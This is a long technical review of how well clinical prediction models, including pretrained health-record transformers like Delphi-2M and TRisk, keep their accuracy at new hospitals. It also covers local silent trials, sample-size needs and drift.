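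The spread is wider when the data come from more varied places. De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, used 14 trials and hospital registries of people with a type of brain haemorrhage, collected on four continents over 30 years. Internal validation gave a C-statistic of 0.77. When the team left out each study in turn and tested the model on it, the C-statistic averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The two extremes came from studies of 327 and 1,500 patients, and their confidence intervals are far apart, so chance cannot explain the gap. A team with only one of these studies could have judged the model useless or excellent, depending on which one it had.

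The method is much less informative when each place has few patients. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* (2026) describes a model for medication discrepancies in 328 dialysis patients at four centres. Bootstrapping gave an AUROC of 0.701, but leaving out each centre in turn gave 0.601, with results from 0.46 to 0.79. Leaving out centres was useful because it revealed a drop in accuracy that bootstrapping alone did not show. The range is harder to interpret because each centre had only 70 to 100 patients, so some of the variation must be chance.

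### How far the registry's figure applies

The registry covers only cardiovascular outcomes and has no models published after March 2015, so applying 0.055 to a retinopathy model, or to one built in 2026, is an extrapolation. Besides the differences between places that Van Calster and colleagues have in mind, τ includes differences in how testers defined the outcome or handled missing inputs. Experts rated most of the registry models they assessed as being at high risk of bias. If the accuracy of badly built models varies more, the accuracy of a good one should vary less than the average suggests.

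Some newer models appear steadier. Reitsma and colleagues describe the C-statistic of SMART2-HF as consistent across risk regions. The external tests included almost 25,000 cases, so chance alone would give the pooled figure a confidence interval of less than ±0.01. The reported interval is about ±0.02, and the extra width implies a τ of roughly 0.03. The AUROCs of FIND-HF in GOLD, Japan and the United States have a standard deviation of 0.034, though three results are too few to rely on. *Saga* (2026) reports that a model for cancer patients predicted progression with an average AUROC of 0.849 when each centre was left out in turn, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres.

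When accuracy is very high, a small standard deviation can understate how much accuracy varies between places. In *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025), the average C-statistic across eight research centres was 0.938, with a standard deviation of 0.023. The maximum is 1, so scores this high have little room to rise. On the log-odds scale, which allows for this, the standard deviation is about 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a typical model in the registry. Some of these centres were small, so part of the 0.40 is probably due to chance.

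The average is also a poor guide to any particular model. By the registry's estimates, τ lies between about 0.03 and 0.09 for 95% of models. With a τ of 0.03, a model averaging 0.75 would almost always score between 0.69 and 0.81, which many hospitals would find acceptable. With a τ of 0.09, the range would be 0.57 to 0.93. A wide average spread is therefore a poor reason to reject a model that has performed consistently in twenty tests, though it is a good reason to doubt one that has been tested only once or twice.

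Statisticians who stress good methods mostly accept this. Collins and colleagues call the term "validation" ill defined and warn that people can mistake it for approval. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, propose saying that a model is "validated for" a stated population and setting, which seems a better rule than never using the word. Their example is a model developed and tested in Manchester to detect heart attacks in patients with chest pain. Those tests are of limited value to a London hospital, but if accuracy varied little across many British hospitals, that would give some confidence about the rest. The disagreement is about how much confidence repeated good results elsewhere should give, which depends on τ.

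### What data would narrow the interval

More tests of the same model help mainly by showing whether its own τ is above or below average, and this takes quite a few tests. Even when each test is very large, an estimate of τ from five places has a standard error of about a third of its value, and an estimate from 20 places has one of about a sixth. Developers can run this many tests easily with a database that covers many sites. *Development and validation of clinical prediction models for personalized renal function monitoring* (2026), a protocol for models of kidney function in people with heart failure, describes a plan to leave out each of nine English regions in turn.

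Building a model on data from more places also helps, up to a limit. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, simulated predictions of a continuous measurement, such as length of stay, in centres that had contributed no data. Drawing the model's 200 patients from 40 centres instead of 5 cut the average squared error from 5.90 to 5.21. This removed about three-quarters of the avoidable error, because differences between centres and between patients caused an error of 5.00 that data from other centres could not reduce.

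Researchers could also try to explain the variation. If a model does well wherever patients resemble those it was built on, a hospital with similar patients can expect a narrower range. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, score each outside patient by similarity to the development data and measure accuracy separately for similar and dissimilar patients. They tested this on Dutch records of deaths after heart valve replacement. In some tests, a model looked poor overall but did as well in certain groups of patients as it had in internal validation. In others, accuracy was acceptable overall but poor in a subgroup. Researchers can reweight these results to match the patients of a hospital where the model has not been tested, as Sperrin and colleagues suggest, but this corrects only for differences that the records capture.

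Testing a model on local patients narrows the interval fastest. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, a test on about 540 local patients, 27 of whom develop the disease, would estimate an AUROC of 0.75 to within 0.11 on either side. If τ is 0.055, that is as precise as an unlimited number of tests elsewhere, and combining the two would narrow the range to about 0.08 on either side. Outside results are more informative when a model's AUROC varies less between places. For the English heart failure models, with a τ of 0.024, a practice would need around 130 cases of its own to match the precision already available from other practices' results.

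## The view that each hospital should test a model on its own patients, repeatedly

If a model's accuracy at a new hospital is hard to predict, the hospital can measure it directly. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, want every hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and repeatedly while it is in use. They borrowed the idea from the software industry, where engineers monitor and retrain models after release.

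Supporters of this view object that people treat external validation as final proof that a model is safe and reliable, when it covers only one or a few sets of patients. Researchers often choose those patients because their data are easy to get, and companies then sell the model across many regions. Epic's sepsis model, an acute-care alarm, made the problem widely known when it did much worse in later hospital tests than the company had reported. An AUROC from another hospital's records also cannot show whether doctors will act on the scores or whether patients will benefit.

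In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argued that a model's usefulness in one place matters more than its accuracy everywhere. In their invented example, hospital A builds a model to find patients at risk of catching a contagious diarrhoeal infection on the wards, and its staff use it to prevent outbreaks. Hospital B installs the same model and gets poor results because, unlike hospital A, it has no programme to control antibiotic use. The failure at B is no reason for A to stop using the model. Futoma and colleagues think that demanding models that work everywhere often produces models that are mediocre in many places.

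They also think that, even when a model does well locally, staff should know why it works, so that they would know to update it if hospital A ended its antibiotic programme. Improving a model's local accuracy does not always make it less accurate elsewhere. When Haider's team re-estimated the British retinopathy model in Sussex, the model ranked patients better both there and in Glasgow.

### Models that learn how a hospital works

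Youssef and colleagues distinguish biological inputs, such as a blood sugar level, from "operational inputs", which reflect how a hospital delivers care, such as whether a doctor ordered the blood sugar test. They argue that a model with operational inputs will not work everywhere and perhaps should not. If a model of hospital readmission did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how, since patients, care and record-keeping differ so much. A year earlier, in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), team member Nigam Shah said that models based on biology alone should work the same way for all people.

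Few models built on health records use purely biological inputs. A furosemide prescription shows that a doctor decided to treat fluid retention, and a diagnosis code shows that somebody made the diagnosis and entered it. An early-warning model is supposed to help before a doctor suspects the disease and orders tests, but *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that models relying on the results of investigations may lack important inputs at that stage.

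Even so, a model can use data shaped by local care and still transfer well. FIND-HF relies on diagnosis codes, but its ranking of patients by risk held up in American records. It also relies heavily on age, which does not depend on local practice. Models therefore depend on local practice to different degrees, according to their inputs, and a hospital cannot assume that every model built on health records will fail elsewhere.

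### From past records to repeated checks

Youssef and colleagues outline a procedure in four steps. For a model that predicts heart failure within a year, it could work like this:

1. In January 2027, the hospital takes each patient's record as it stood on 1 January 2026, calculates the scores, and counts who received a heart failure code during 2026.
2. The model then runs on live records. The hospital stores the scores but does not show them to clinicians.
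3. The hospital fine-tunes the model with the data from this silent period.
4. Clinicians start to see the scores, and the hospital repeats the test at intervals.

*STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent trials in pathology, defines a silent trial as running a frozen model on live data in the place where clinicians would use it, with the predictions hidden. Such a trial can reveal faults that a test on past records would miss. For example, a blood result in the completed record may have arrived too late for the live model to use. A hospital can find missing or late inputs within weeks.

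Measuring accuracy takes much longer for a chronic disease. A patient scored in January 2027 has no final one-year outcome until January 2028, or three-year retinopathy outcome until 2030. Youssef and colleagues suggest that even small amounts of local data from a short period can be valuable, and cite a patient deterioration model that its developers adapted to Covid-19 in the first weeks of the pandemic. But among 10,000 people with a yearly heart failure risk of 1%, six weeks would bring only about 12 new cases.

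Fine-tuning changes the model, so a hospital cannot fairly test the new version on the data it used for fine-tuning. Unless the hospital holds back some patients' records or runs a second silent period, the first fair test will come after clinicians have started using the scores.

By then, the scores may be affecting the outcome. Treatment can prevent some of the predicted illness, but the scores can also lead doctors to find more of it. If a doctor sees a high score, orders a heart scan and finds disease that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, the diagnosis enters the patient's record and the model looks more accurate. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends that evaluators either show that the model did not influence care or keep a comparison in which the scores stay hidden.

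Practice falls well short of repeated local testing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported the AUROC or similar measures, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against the local patients' actual clinical condition. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials. An international project, CANAIRI, is writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

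### Why accuracy drifts

A hospital has to repeat its tests because patients and care change after the model is built. Sperrin and colleagues point out that hospitals always use a model after the period in which researchers tested it. Futoma and colleagues give the example of intensive care units that began to ventilate patients with smaller breaths. More patients survived, so models from before the change would no longer fit. In heart failure, a new guideline could lead general practitioners to order more blood tests, and recorded cases would rise even if the disease had not become more common.

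The clearest measurements of drift come from acute care, including the EuroSCORE and acute kidney injury models. For chronic disease, the Los Angeles retinopathy model is a limited example. Its AUROC barely changed in the patients seen in 2018, but retinopathy was about 30% less common among them than in the earlier group. If the average predicted risk had not changed, the model would have predicted 1.4 cases for every one that occurred. Part of the difference in prevalence probably came from how the team selected the later patients, so the comparison does not isolate drift. It also covers too short a time to show how the model would perform after five or ten years.

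### How many patients a local test needs

The usual rule of thumb is that an external validation study should include at least 100 people who develop the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman recommended this in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (2015), after drawing samples of different sizes from a large dataset and examining how the results of six published models varied.

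If 1% of patients develop heart failure in a year, observing 100 cases in a year requires following 10,000 patients. The table shows how precise the results would be for a model with a true AUROC of 0.786 whose average predicted risk is correct. The AUROC intervals come from Hanley and McNeil's formula. The last column assumes a practice with 3,900 patients aged 55 or over, the average in Takada's English heart failure data.

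| Cases | Patients followed for a year | 95% interval for AUROC | 95% interval for observed ÷ expected cases | Time needed by one practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 3,900 | 0.70 to 0.87 | 0.73 to 1.37 | 1 year |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.73 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 2.6 years |
| 200 | 20,000 | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.87 to 1.15 | 5 years |
| 400 | 40,000 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 10 years |

A practice that waits five years to collect 200 cases tests the model partly on patients from before any recent change. Detecting drift takes even more patients. Suppose observed cases fall from 100% to 80% of the expected number between two yearly tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, each test would need about 350 expected cases, or 35,000 patients. Nine practices of this size could reach that number by pooling their data, but the average could hide large differences between practices.

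Current guidance replaces the rule of thumb with a calculation for each model. In the third part of their 2024 series, Riley and colleagues show how to calculate the number of patients needed for each measure of accuracy, and they advise testers to use the largest of these numbers. The calculation depends on how common the outcome is, how well the model is expected to rank patients and how widely its predicted risks are spread. In their example, a model predicts deterioration in hospital patients with Covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 required 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. With only 100 who deteriorated, the calibration curve could vary by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of its range, even though the model's predicted risks were correct.

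Testing a model on a rare outcome takes more patients but can take fewer cases, because each case can be compared with many people who stay well. For the heart failure model in the table, estimating the slope with the same precision would take about 145 cases among 14,500 patients, if the predicted log-odds follow a bell curve both in people with the disease and in people without it.

A hospital can also make a reasonable decision without this much precision. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) argues that a model is worth using if its expected net benefit is higher than that of the alternatives, however uncertain the estimate. By this reasoning, a small practice could combine 39 local cases with results from elsewhere and act on the best estimate, though it would be more likely to make the wrong decision than if it had more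 data.

Testing a model on more local patients cannot remove all uncertainty about its performance. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, distinguish uncertainty due to the test sample from uncertainty due to building the model on a limited number of patients. In their case study, model building accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score, a measure of overall error, but 78% of the variance in the calibration slope. Even an unlimited test sample would have narrowed the interval for the slope by only about 12%. Uncertainty from model building matters most to a hospital that plans to rebuild or refit the model. If the hospital will use the model as supplied, the ordinary interval shows how precisely it has measured that model's accuracy.

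### How many hospitals test their models

Most American hospitals that use predictive models report some local testing. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey on whether hospitals had evaluated their models on data from their own hospital or health system. In 2024, 82% had checked at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had checked all or most, up from 63% in 2023. Also in 2024, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least a few models after installation, and 58% had done so for all or most.

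Among independent hospitals, 41% had checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 38% monitored all or most of them after installation, compared with 76% and 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. The difference in local testing could be smaller, because a hospital in a system could count a test on data from elsewhere in that system. The survey also had no question about how many patients the tests included, and it covered models for billing and scheduling as well as for disease.

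More recent surveys do not show whether testing has improved. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, but it gives no figures on local evaluation. *Validation and Trust* (UPMC Enterprises, 2026), a much smaller survey of 25 health system leaders, reports that 92% evaluated outside AI products before using them. These products were mostly for clinical notes and billing. The methods ranged from formal tests to limited pilots, and only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing. UPMC has an interest in the finding because it has built its own platform for such tests.

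All these surveys cover hospitals or health systems. General practices, where a model like FIND-HF would identify most of its patients, are usually smaller and may have nobody who can test it.

### Small clinics, buyers and targeted validation

Youssef and colleagues work at Stanford, Oxford and Duke, which have their own data scientists. In *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of their argument, they respond to the objection that some sites have no data for a test. They expect access to past records to become normal and recommend a pilot phase where it is missing. They reject relying on results from a similar hospital instead, because there is no validated measure of how similar two populations are, and because hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and routines.

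A pilot helps more with missing data than with a shortage of staff or cases. In a practice with 39 heart failure cases a year, it would reveal broken inputs but provide little evidence about accuracy for several years.

Hospitals also need evidence before they install a model. They cannot run silent trials of every available model, so outside results help them decide which ones to try. Even a test on past records requires the seller to provide the model or the hospital to share its data. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2026) reports that some leaders in the UPMC survey said validation can be difficult when the AI is embedded in a vendor's platform. This arrangement is common, since Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their record supplier. Youssef and colleagues themselves accept that external validation builds confidence in a model's accuracy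 for a well-defined population.

Sperrin and colleagues offer a compromise called targeted validation, in which researchers first name the model's intended population and setting, then choose test data to match. Testing a chest-pain model in Australia and New Zealand would be valuable to a hospital there, but it offers little evidence for using the model in British hospitals. Tests elsewhere also add little when a hospital builds a model from its own records for its own patients.

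When a hospital has no suitable data, Sperrin and colleagues describe a "validation gap" between the patients in existing tests and the patients the hospital wants to use the model for. They recommend describing the differences and correcting for them where possible. If the model has done well across existing tests in sufficiently similar places, a full new test may be unnecessary. They also warn that many locally adjusted versions of a model would be difficult to track and maintain, a problem that Youssef and colleagues hardly discuss.

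The two groups agree that a model's accuracy matters where it will be used and can change over time. They differ on whether a hospital can ever rely on results from similar places. Targeted validation seems more workable for small practices, provided somebody has tested the model in enough similar ones. For a large health system with thousands of cases a year, a local test is a relatively small burden, and there is little reason to skip it.

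### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could compare the two approaches in a database that covers many practices, such as the 225 that Takada's team used. They would forecast the model's accuracy at each practice for the following year, once from that practice's own past results and once from the results of similar practices. They would then check which approach's forecasts were closer to the accuracy observed that year.

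A small practice may gain more from checking the model's average predicted risk than from measuring its own AUROC, which shows how well the model ranks patients. In Takada's data, a practice with 39 cases a year would need more than three years of its own results to learn as much about ranking as other practices' results already show. For the ratio of observed to expected cases, other practices' results leave a range of 0.64 to 1.41. A year of local data would narrow it to about ±35%, and five years to about ±15%.

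Repeating the comparison over ten years would show how often to test. If accuracy changes less from year to year than the chance error in a local test, yearly testing will mostly produce false alarms about drift. To find out whether repeated testing helps patients, researchers would have to assign some health systems to regular local tests and others to a single test before installation, then count the missed diagnoses and unnecessary scans in each group. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how health services oversee AI after installation, found little direct evidence even on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice.

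## The view that models can be built to work elsewhere

A practice with 39 new heart failure cases a year learns little from testing a model on its own patients, so it would benefit greatly from a model that stayed accurate without local testing. Some developers think better design can produce such a model, or come close. They have tried converting all records to one format, training only on relations that should hold everywhere, and pretraining on records from huge numbers of patients. These approaches address different causes of failure, and several recent models combine a common format with pretraining.

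### One format for every record

A model can use a diagnosis only if its code matches one in the training data, and British and American health systems code the same illness, drug or operation differently. The OMOP Common Data Model gives every health system the same tables for data such as diagnoses, drugs, measurements and visits, and one standard vocabulary for the entries. OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international research network, maintains the format and the tables for translating local codes into that vocabulary. Hospitals in the network can run the same program on their own records and share only summary results, so patient data stays at the hospital. This makes external validation much easier, which may be the format's most useful effect.

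Without a shared format, records have to be converted for each test. In *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in patients*, Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built TRisk, a model that predicts death in people with heart failure, on English records and then tested it on records from a Boston hospital. They first had to convert older American diagnosis codes to newer ones, American drug codes to British drug groups, and American procedure codes to an intermediate vocabulary and then to British codes. They used OHDSI's vocabularies for the drugs and procedures. Each conversion can lose detail. For example, they matched many drugs to sections of the British National Formulary, which puts all diuretics in one group.

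Converting records to a common format does not add entries that nobody made, so furosemide from a hospital pharmacy could still be missing from a general practice's data. Hospitals that share a format may also use different parts of its vocabulary. Pang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CEHR-XGPT*, trained a model on OMOP-format records of about 2.6 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. When they applied it to OMOP records of a sample of 6,739 Stanford patients, they found more than 5,000 standard codes that were not in the Columbia records.

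### Relations that should hold everywhere

Supporters of causal models start with a diagram of what causes what. A simple diagram for undiagnosed heart failure has an arrow from high blood pressure to heart failure, because years of high pressure damage the heart. It also has arrows from both heart failure and local prescribing habits to a furosemide prescription. The effect of blood pressure on the heart is biological and should be much the same everywhere, but the link between heart failure and furosemide varies with those habits.

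In an invented example, 40% of the people at each of two hospitals have high blood pressure. Of these, 5% have undiagnosed heart failure, compared with 1% of everyone else. Doctors at hospital A often prescribe furosemide for breathlessness before they order a heart scan, so 60% of people with undiagnosed heart failure take it, compared with 5% of others. Doctors at hospital B scan first, so patients there who take furosemide for heart failure have already been diagnosed. Of the remaining patients, 10% take it for other reasons, whether or not they have undiagnosed heart failure. The table shows how two models built at hospital A would perform. The last two columns are for a patient at hospital B who has high blood pressure and takes furosemide.

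| Inputs | AUROC at A | AUROC at B | Predicted risk at B | True risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5% | 5% |
| Blood pressure and furosemide | 0.85 | 0.66 | 39% | 5% |

Leaving out furosemide makes the model safe to move to another hospital, but it lowers AUROC at hospital A by 0.16. It improves ranking at hospital B only slightly, and that gain depends on furosemide having no link to undiagnosed heart failure there. If furosemide were twice as common at B among people with undiagnosed heart failure as among others (20% against 10%), the two models would rank patients equally well, but the predicted risk of 39% would still be about four times too high. The argument for stable inputs is therefore stronger for calibration than for ranking.

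Developers rarely know the whole diagram, so invariant learning tries to find the stable relations from data. It trains one model on several hospitals at once and penalises it if its predictions need different corrections at different hospitals. A well-known method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for the model with the lowest total of:

prediction error + λ × (effect of rescaling)²

with both terms added up over all the training hospitals. The effect of rescaling is how fast the error at a hospital changes when all the predicted log-odds there grow by the same small proportion, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is zero when rescaling would not help, which is close to saying that the calibration slope is 1. The method therefore searches for a model with the right slope at every training hospital, not just on average.

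It can detect only habits that differ between those hospitals. If they all prescribe as hospital A does, furosemide will look like a stable predictor, and the model will still fail at hospital B. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) also proposes separating the effects of local practice from the patterns of the disease itself. But the training of the large record models of 2025 and 2026, described below, rewards any pattern that predicts the next entry or the outcome, whether biology or local habit produced it.

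### Pretraining on millions of records

Developers usually pretrain a foundation model by training it to predict the next entry in each patient's record from the earlier ones. This method doesn't require them to define an outcome first, so almost every entry becomes a training example. They hope the model will learn general patterns of disease, depend less on any single entry, and need data from fewer patients when a hospital adapts it to a particular prediction.

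A new hospital can use such a model in three ways. It can run the model unchanged, as external validation requires. It can keep the model's weights fixed and train a small classifier on top with local patients' data, which is called linear probing. Or it can fine-tune the model by continuing to train all its weights on that data. Linear probing and fine-tuning are both forms of updating.

Delphi-2M, one of the best-known examples, adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model, to medical histories. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, gave it diagnosis codes with the patient's age at each one, as well as sex, body mass index, smoking and alcohol use. By current standards it is tiny, with 2.2 million weights. For each person it estimates a rate, λ, for every one of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. Two formulas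 turn the rates into predictions:

chance that disease j comes next = λ_j / (sum of all the rates)

chance of disease j within t years = 1 − e^(−λ_j × t)

Suppose a man has a yearly rate of 0.02 for heart failure and 0.08 for all other new diagnoses combined. The chance that heart failure is his next new diagnosis is 0.02/0.10, or 20%, and his chance of getting it within a year is about 2%. The formulas assume that the rates stay constant, which is reasonable only over short periods, so the model updates them as he ages and receives new diagnoses.

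### Delphi-2M: from British volunteers to Danish patients

The Delphi-2M team trained its model on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank and ran it, with unchanged weights, on the national registers of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. In both countries the model used each person's history up to a fixed date. The team then skipped a year and counted new diagnoses in the year after that. The average AUROC was 0.69 in Britain and 0.67 in Denmark. The paper also reports 0.76, but that is for predicting the next diagnosis in British participants held back from training, which often came soon after the previous one, so comparing it with the Danish 0.67 would exaggerate the fall.

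Even the fall of 0.02 may slightly overstate how much the move to Denmark reduced the model's accuracy. The Danish registers had no data on body mass index, smoking or alcohol, so the model ran without them. The British test mostly covered later diagnoses in the same people whose earlier records had trained the model, which may have slightly improved its result there.

However, 0.69 is a modest starting point. The model lost about 11% of its advantage over guessing, the same as the median for the older cardiovascular models in the Tufts registry, though rounding in the published figures means the loss could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The registry's losses also partly reflect overfitting in the original results, which the later-period British test should largely avoid. Delphi-2M kept most of its ranking ability, but the result doesn't show that pretraining made it transfer better to new settings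 than ordinary models do.

The average also covers hundreds of diseases, some of which had much lower AUROCs in Denmark. The AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.09 across diseases in each country and a correlation of 0.76 between countries. If the differences follow a bell curve, about one disease in six had an AUROC at least 0.08 lower in Denmark, and more than a third had a higher AUROC there. Chance accounts for part of this spread, because the team included any disease with at least 25 cases.

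Shmatko and colleagues conclude that such models are largely applicable across national healthcare systems even without fine-tuning. For ranking, this is a fair conclusion from one test between two northern European countries with public health services. But the paper's main text does not report whether the predicted rates were accurate in Denmark, and the London retinopathy model's results in Chennai showed that predicted risks can be far off even when ranking remains accurate. Delphi-2M had also learned some peculiarities of UK Biobank, such as which data sources were available for each person.

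Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less accurately in Britain than a single blood test, HbA1c. That is a demanding comparison, because doctors use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes. Still, the test is cheap and most clinics already have it, while Delphi-2M uses no blood results. This probably also limits its predictions of retinopathy, since most models that predict that disease from health records use HbA1c. For cardiovascular disease and dementia, Delphi-2M was about as accurate as the scores doctors already use. Its main advantage is that it covers more than 1,000 diseases in one model.

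### TRisk: from English practices to a Boston hospital

TRisk uses a similar kind of neural network, a transformer, but its developers trained it directly to predict death in heart failure, so it is not strictly a foundation model. It is still a test of whether a large model trained on a large set of records will work elsewhere. It uses a patient's full history of diagnoses, drugs and procedures, with more than 4,000 possible codes. Rao and colleagues trained it on 304,152 patients from 1,063 English general practices and tested it on 99,382 patients from another 355. Its C-statistic for death within three years was 0.845, compared with 0.728 for a version of the MAGGIC score adapted to health records and 0.754 for a random forest using the same codes as TRisk.

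The team acknowledges that MAGGIC was at a disadvantage because the records lacked one of its main inputs, a measure of how well the heart pumps, and symptom grades were missing for 96.6% of patients. The random forest did not have that problem, so TRisk's lead over it is better evidence that the order and timing of entries help prediction.

The team obtained the headline C-statistic of 0.802 at the Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, by fine-tuning TRisk on 40% of the hospital's 21,767 heart failure patients and testing it on the other 60%. This result therefore measures how well a locally updated model works on more patients from the same hospital. The team also tested the original model from England and one trained only in Boston. The preprint *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure* (Rao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025)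 is the source of the results in the table. It shows the original model's C-statistic only in a chart, but reports that fine-tuning added about 0.04, which puts the original model near 0.76.

| Version, tested on 13,060 Boston patients | C-statistic | Precision-recall area, three years | Average error in predicted risk, three years | Average error in predicted risk, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
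| English model, unchanged | About 0.76 | 0.551 | 17 points | 31 points |
| English model, fine-tuned in Boston | 0.802 | 0.693 | 5 points | 5 points |
| Trained only in Boston | About 0.5 | 0.361 | 7 points | 9 points |

The precision-recall area is higher when a larger share of the patients a model flags go on to die and the model misses fewer deaths. The errors are average gaps between predicted and observed risk, in percentage points.

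When TRisk was used unchanged, its ranking score fell by about 0.085 between England and Boston, or a quarter of its advantage over guessing. That is twice the fall implied by the headline figures, and similar to FIND-HF's fall between two British databases. TRisk's predicted risks were much less accurate than its ranking of patients. They were off by an average of 31 percentage points at one year, which would make them useless for advising patients. The model trained only in Boston had smaller errors even though it ranked patients no better than chance, probably because it gave most people a risk close to the average.

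Fine-tuning repaired most of this. It also worked far better than training the same network from scratch on 8,707 patients, so the English records clearly helped. But a network this large needs a lot of data, and a simpler model might have learned enough from the same patients. In Chicago, the Seattle and MAGGIC scores reached 0.71 for death within a year without any local training. A regression with a dozen inputs, fitted to the same 8,707 Boston patients, would have been a more useful comparison, but the team compared TRisk with simpler models only in England.

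The English data follow people through general practice and hospital, while the Boston data come mostly from hospital admissions. Rao and colleagues argue that TRisk captures general clinical patterns, since cardiac arrest and cancer that had spread to the lung had the most influence on its predictions in both countries. This is plausible, and it fits with the model's ranking of patients partly holding up in Boston. They also say the model needs further validation and local recalibration before anyone uses it in a new setting, and its errors in Boston support this.

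The way the study chose when to score patients could affect the results in both countries. The team scored each patient on a random day between the diagnosis of heart failure and the end of follow-up, and for many patients follow-up ended with death. Someone who died ten months after diagnosis could only receive a score within ten months of death. Rao and colleagues say the choice of day did not depend on future survival, but the length of the period they chose it from did. A clinic that scores all its living patients on one date would have a different mix of patients, so TRisk's accuracy there could differ from 0.845 even in England.

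### Models that train again at each hospital

Pang and colleagues describe CEHR-XGPT as generalising effectively to outside data, but they did not test it unchanged at Stanford. In one version, they kept its weights fixed, ignored the codes it did not recognise and trained a classifier on Stanford patients. In the other, they added the missing codes and fine-tuned the whole model. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC for new diagnoses by an average of 1.9%, but the fixed version did better for pancreatic cancer, which was rare in the sample. A hospital with few cases of a disease may therefore get better results by keeping the pretrained weights fixed.

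The case for pretraining is clearer at Columbia itself. For predicting heart failure in people newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, logistic regression on counts of codes had an AUROC of 0.779. CEHR-XGPT scored 0.835 after fine-tuning, and MOTOR, another foundation model trained on Columbia data, scored 0.850. For readmission within 30 days of a heart failure admission, logistic regression scored 0.641, CEHR-XGPT 0.701 and MOTOR 0.692. These gains are useful, but they all come from the hospital whose records the models were trained on.

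CEHR-XGPT can also make predictions with no further training. It generates 50 possible continuations of a patient's record and uses the share that contain the outcome as the predicted risk. For readmission, this gave an AUROC of 0.668 at Columbia, better than the regression. Another hospital could test this method without training the model on its own records, but 50 continuations are too few for a rare outcome. If the true yearly risk is 1%, about 60% of patients will have no case in any of their 50 continuations and receive a predicted risk of zero.

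Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Transformer*, used the design of Delphi-2M to train a new model on 1.69 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with 11 hospitals. They argue that volunteer cohorts and single hospitals give too narrow a picture of routine care. Across almost 900 diseases, the median AUROC for a patient's next diagnosis was 0.871 in people held back from training. The median was 0.713 when the team used records up to the end of 2022 to predict new diagnoses in 2024. The model beat a prediction from age and sex alone for 80% of diseases, but not for death, where it scored 0.693 against 0.716.

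The team did not test DT-Transformer in another health system, so its success shows that the Delphi design also works on routine hospital records, but not that a trained model works elsewhere. The results do show how much the choice of task matters. Half of the next diagnoses came within 42 days, when doctors may already have been investigating the illness. Adding a year's gap lowered the AUROC by 0.158, about eight times Delphi-2M's drop between Britain and Denmark. In the held-back patients, the AUROC also fell to between 0.70 and 0.75 for predictions three years ahead, so most of the 0.158 drop probably comes from the longer wait and little from the later period.

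Zhu and colleagues also tried adding repeat entries for diseases a patient already had, but predictions in the held-back group became slightly worse, apparently because many repeats came from the same episode of care. Adding data to a record therefore does not always make it more informative, and records of care outside the 11 hospitals might add more than further detail from within them.

### Whether pretrained models lose less than simple ones

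Sceptics can accept these results and still object that pretrained models lose accuracy between institutions, as other models do. The evidence so far mostly supports them. TRisk lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing, Delphi-2M lost about as much as a typical older model, and nobody has shown how well CEHR-XGPT or DT-Transformer would work unchanged in another health system. FIND-HF, which has eight inputs and no pretraining, ranked American patients by risk almost as well as British ones.

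A model that loses more accuracy at a new site can still be the better choice if it starts far enough ahead. TRisk's estimated 0.76 in Boston is higher than the adapted MAGGIC score's 0.728 in England. If MAGGIC had kept its 0.728 in Boston, TRisk's lead would have shrunk from 0.117 to about 0.03. A hospital might then reasonably prefer MAGGIC, which it can check by hand, since TRisk needs the complete coded record and hospitals have to ask the developers for its weights. If MAGGIC had fallen as well, TRisk's lead could have stayed large.

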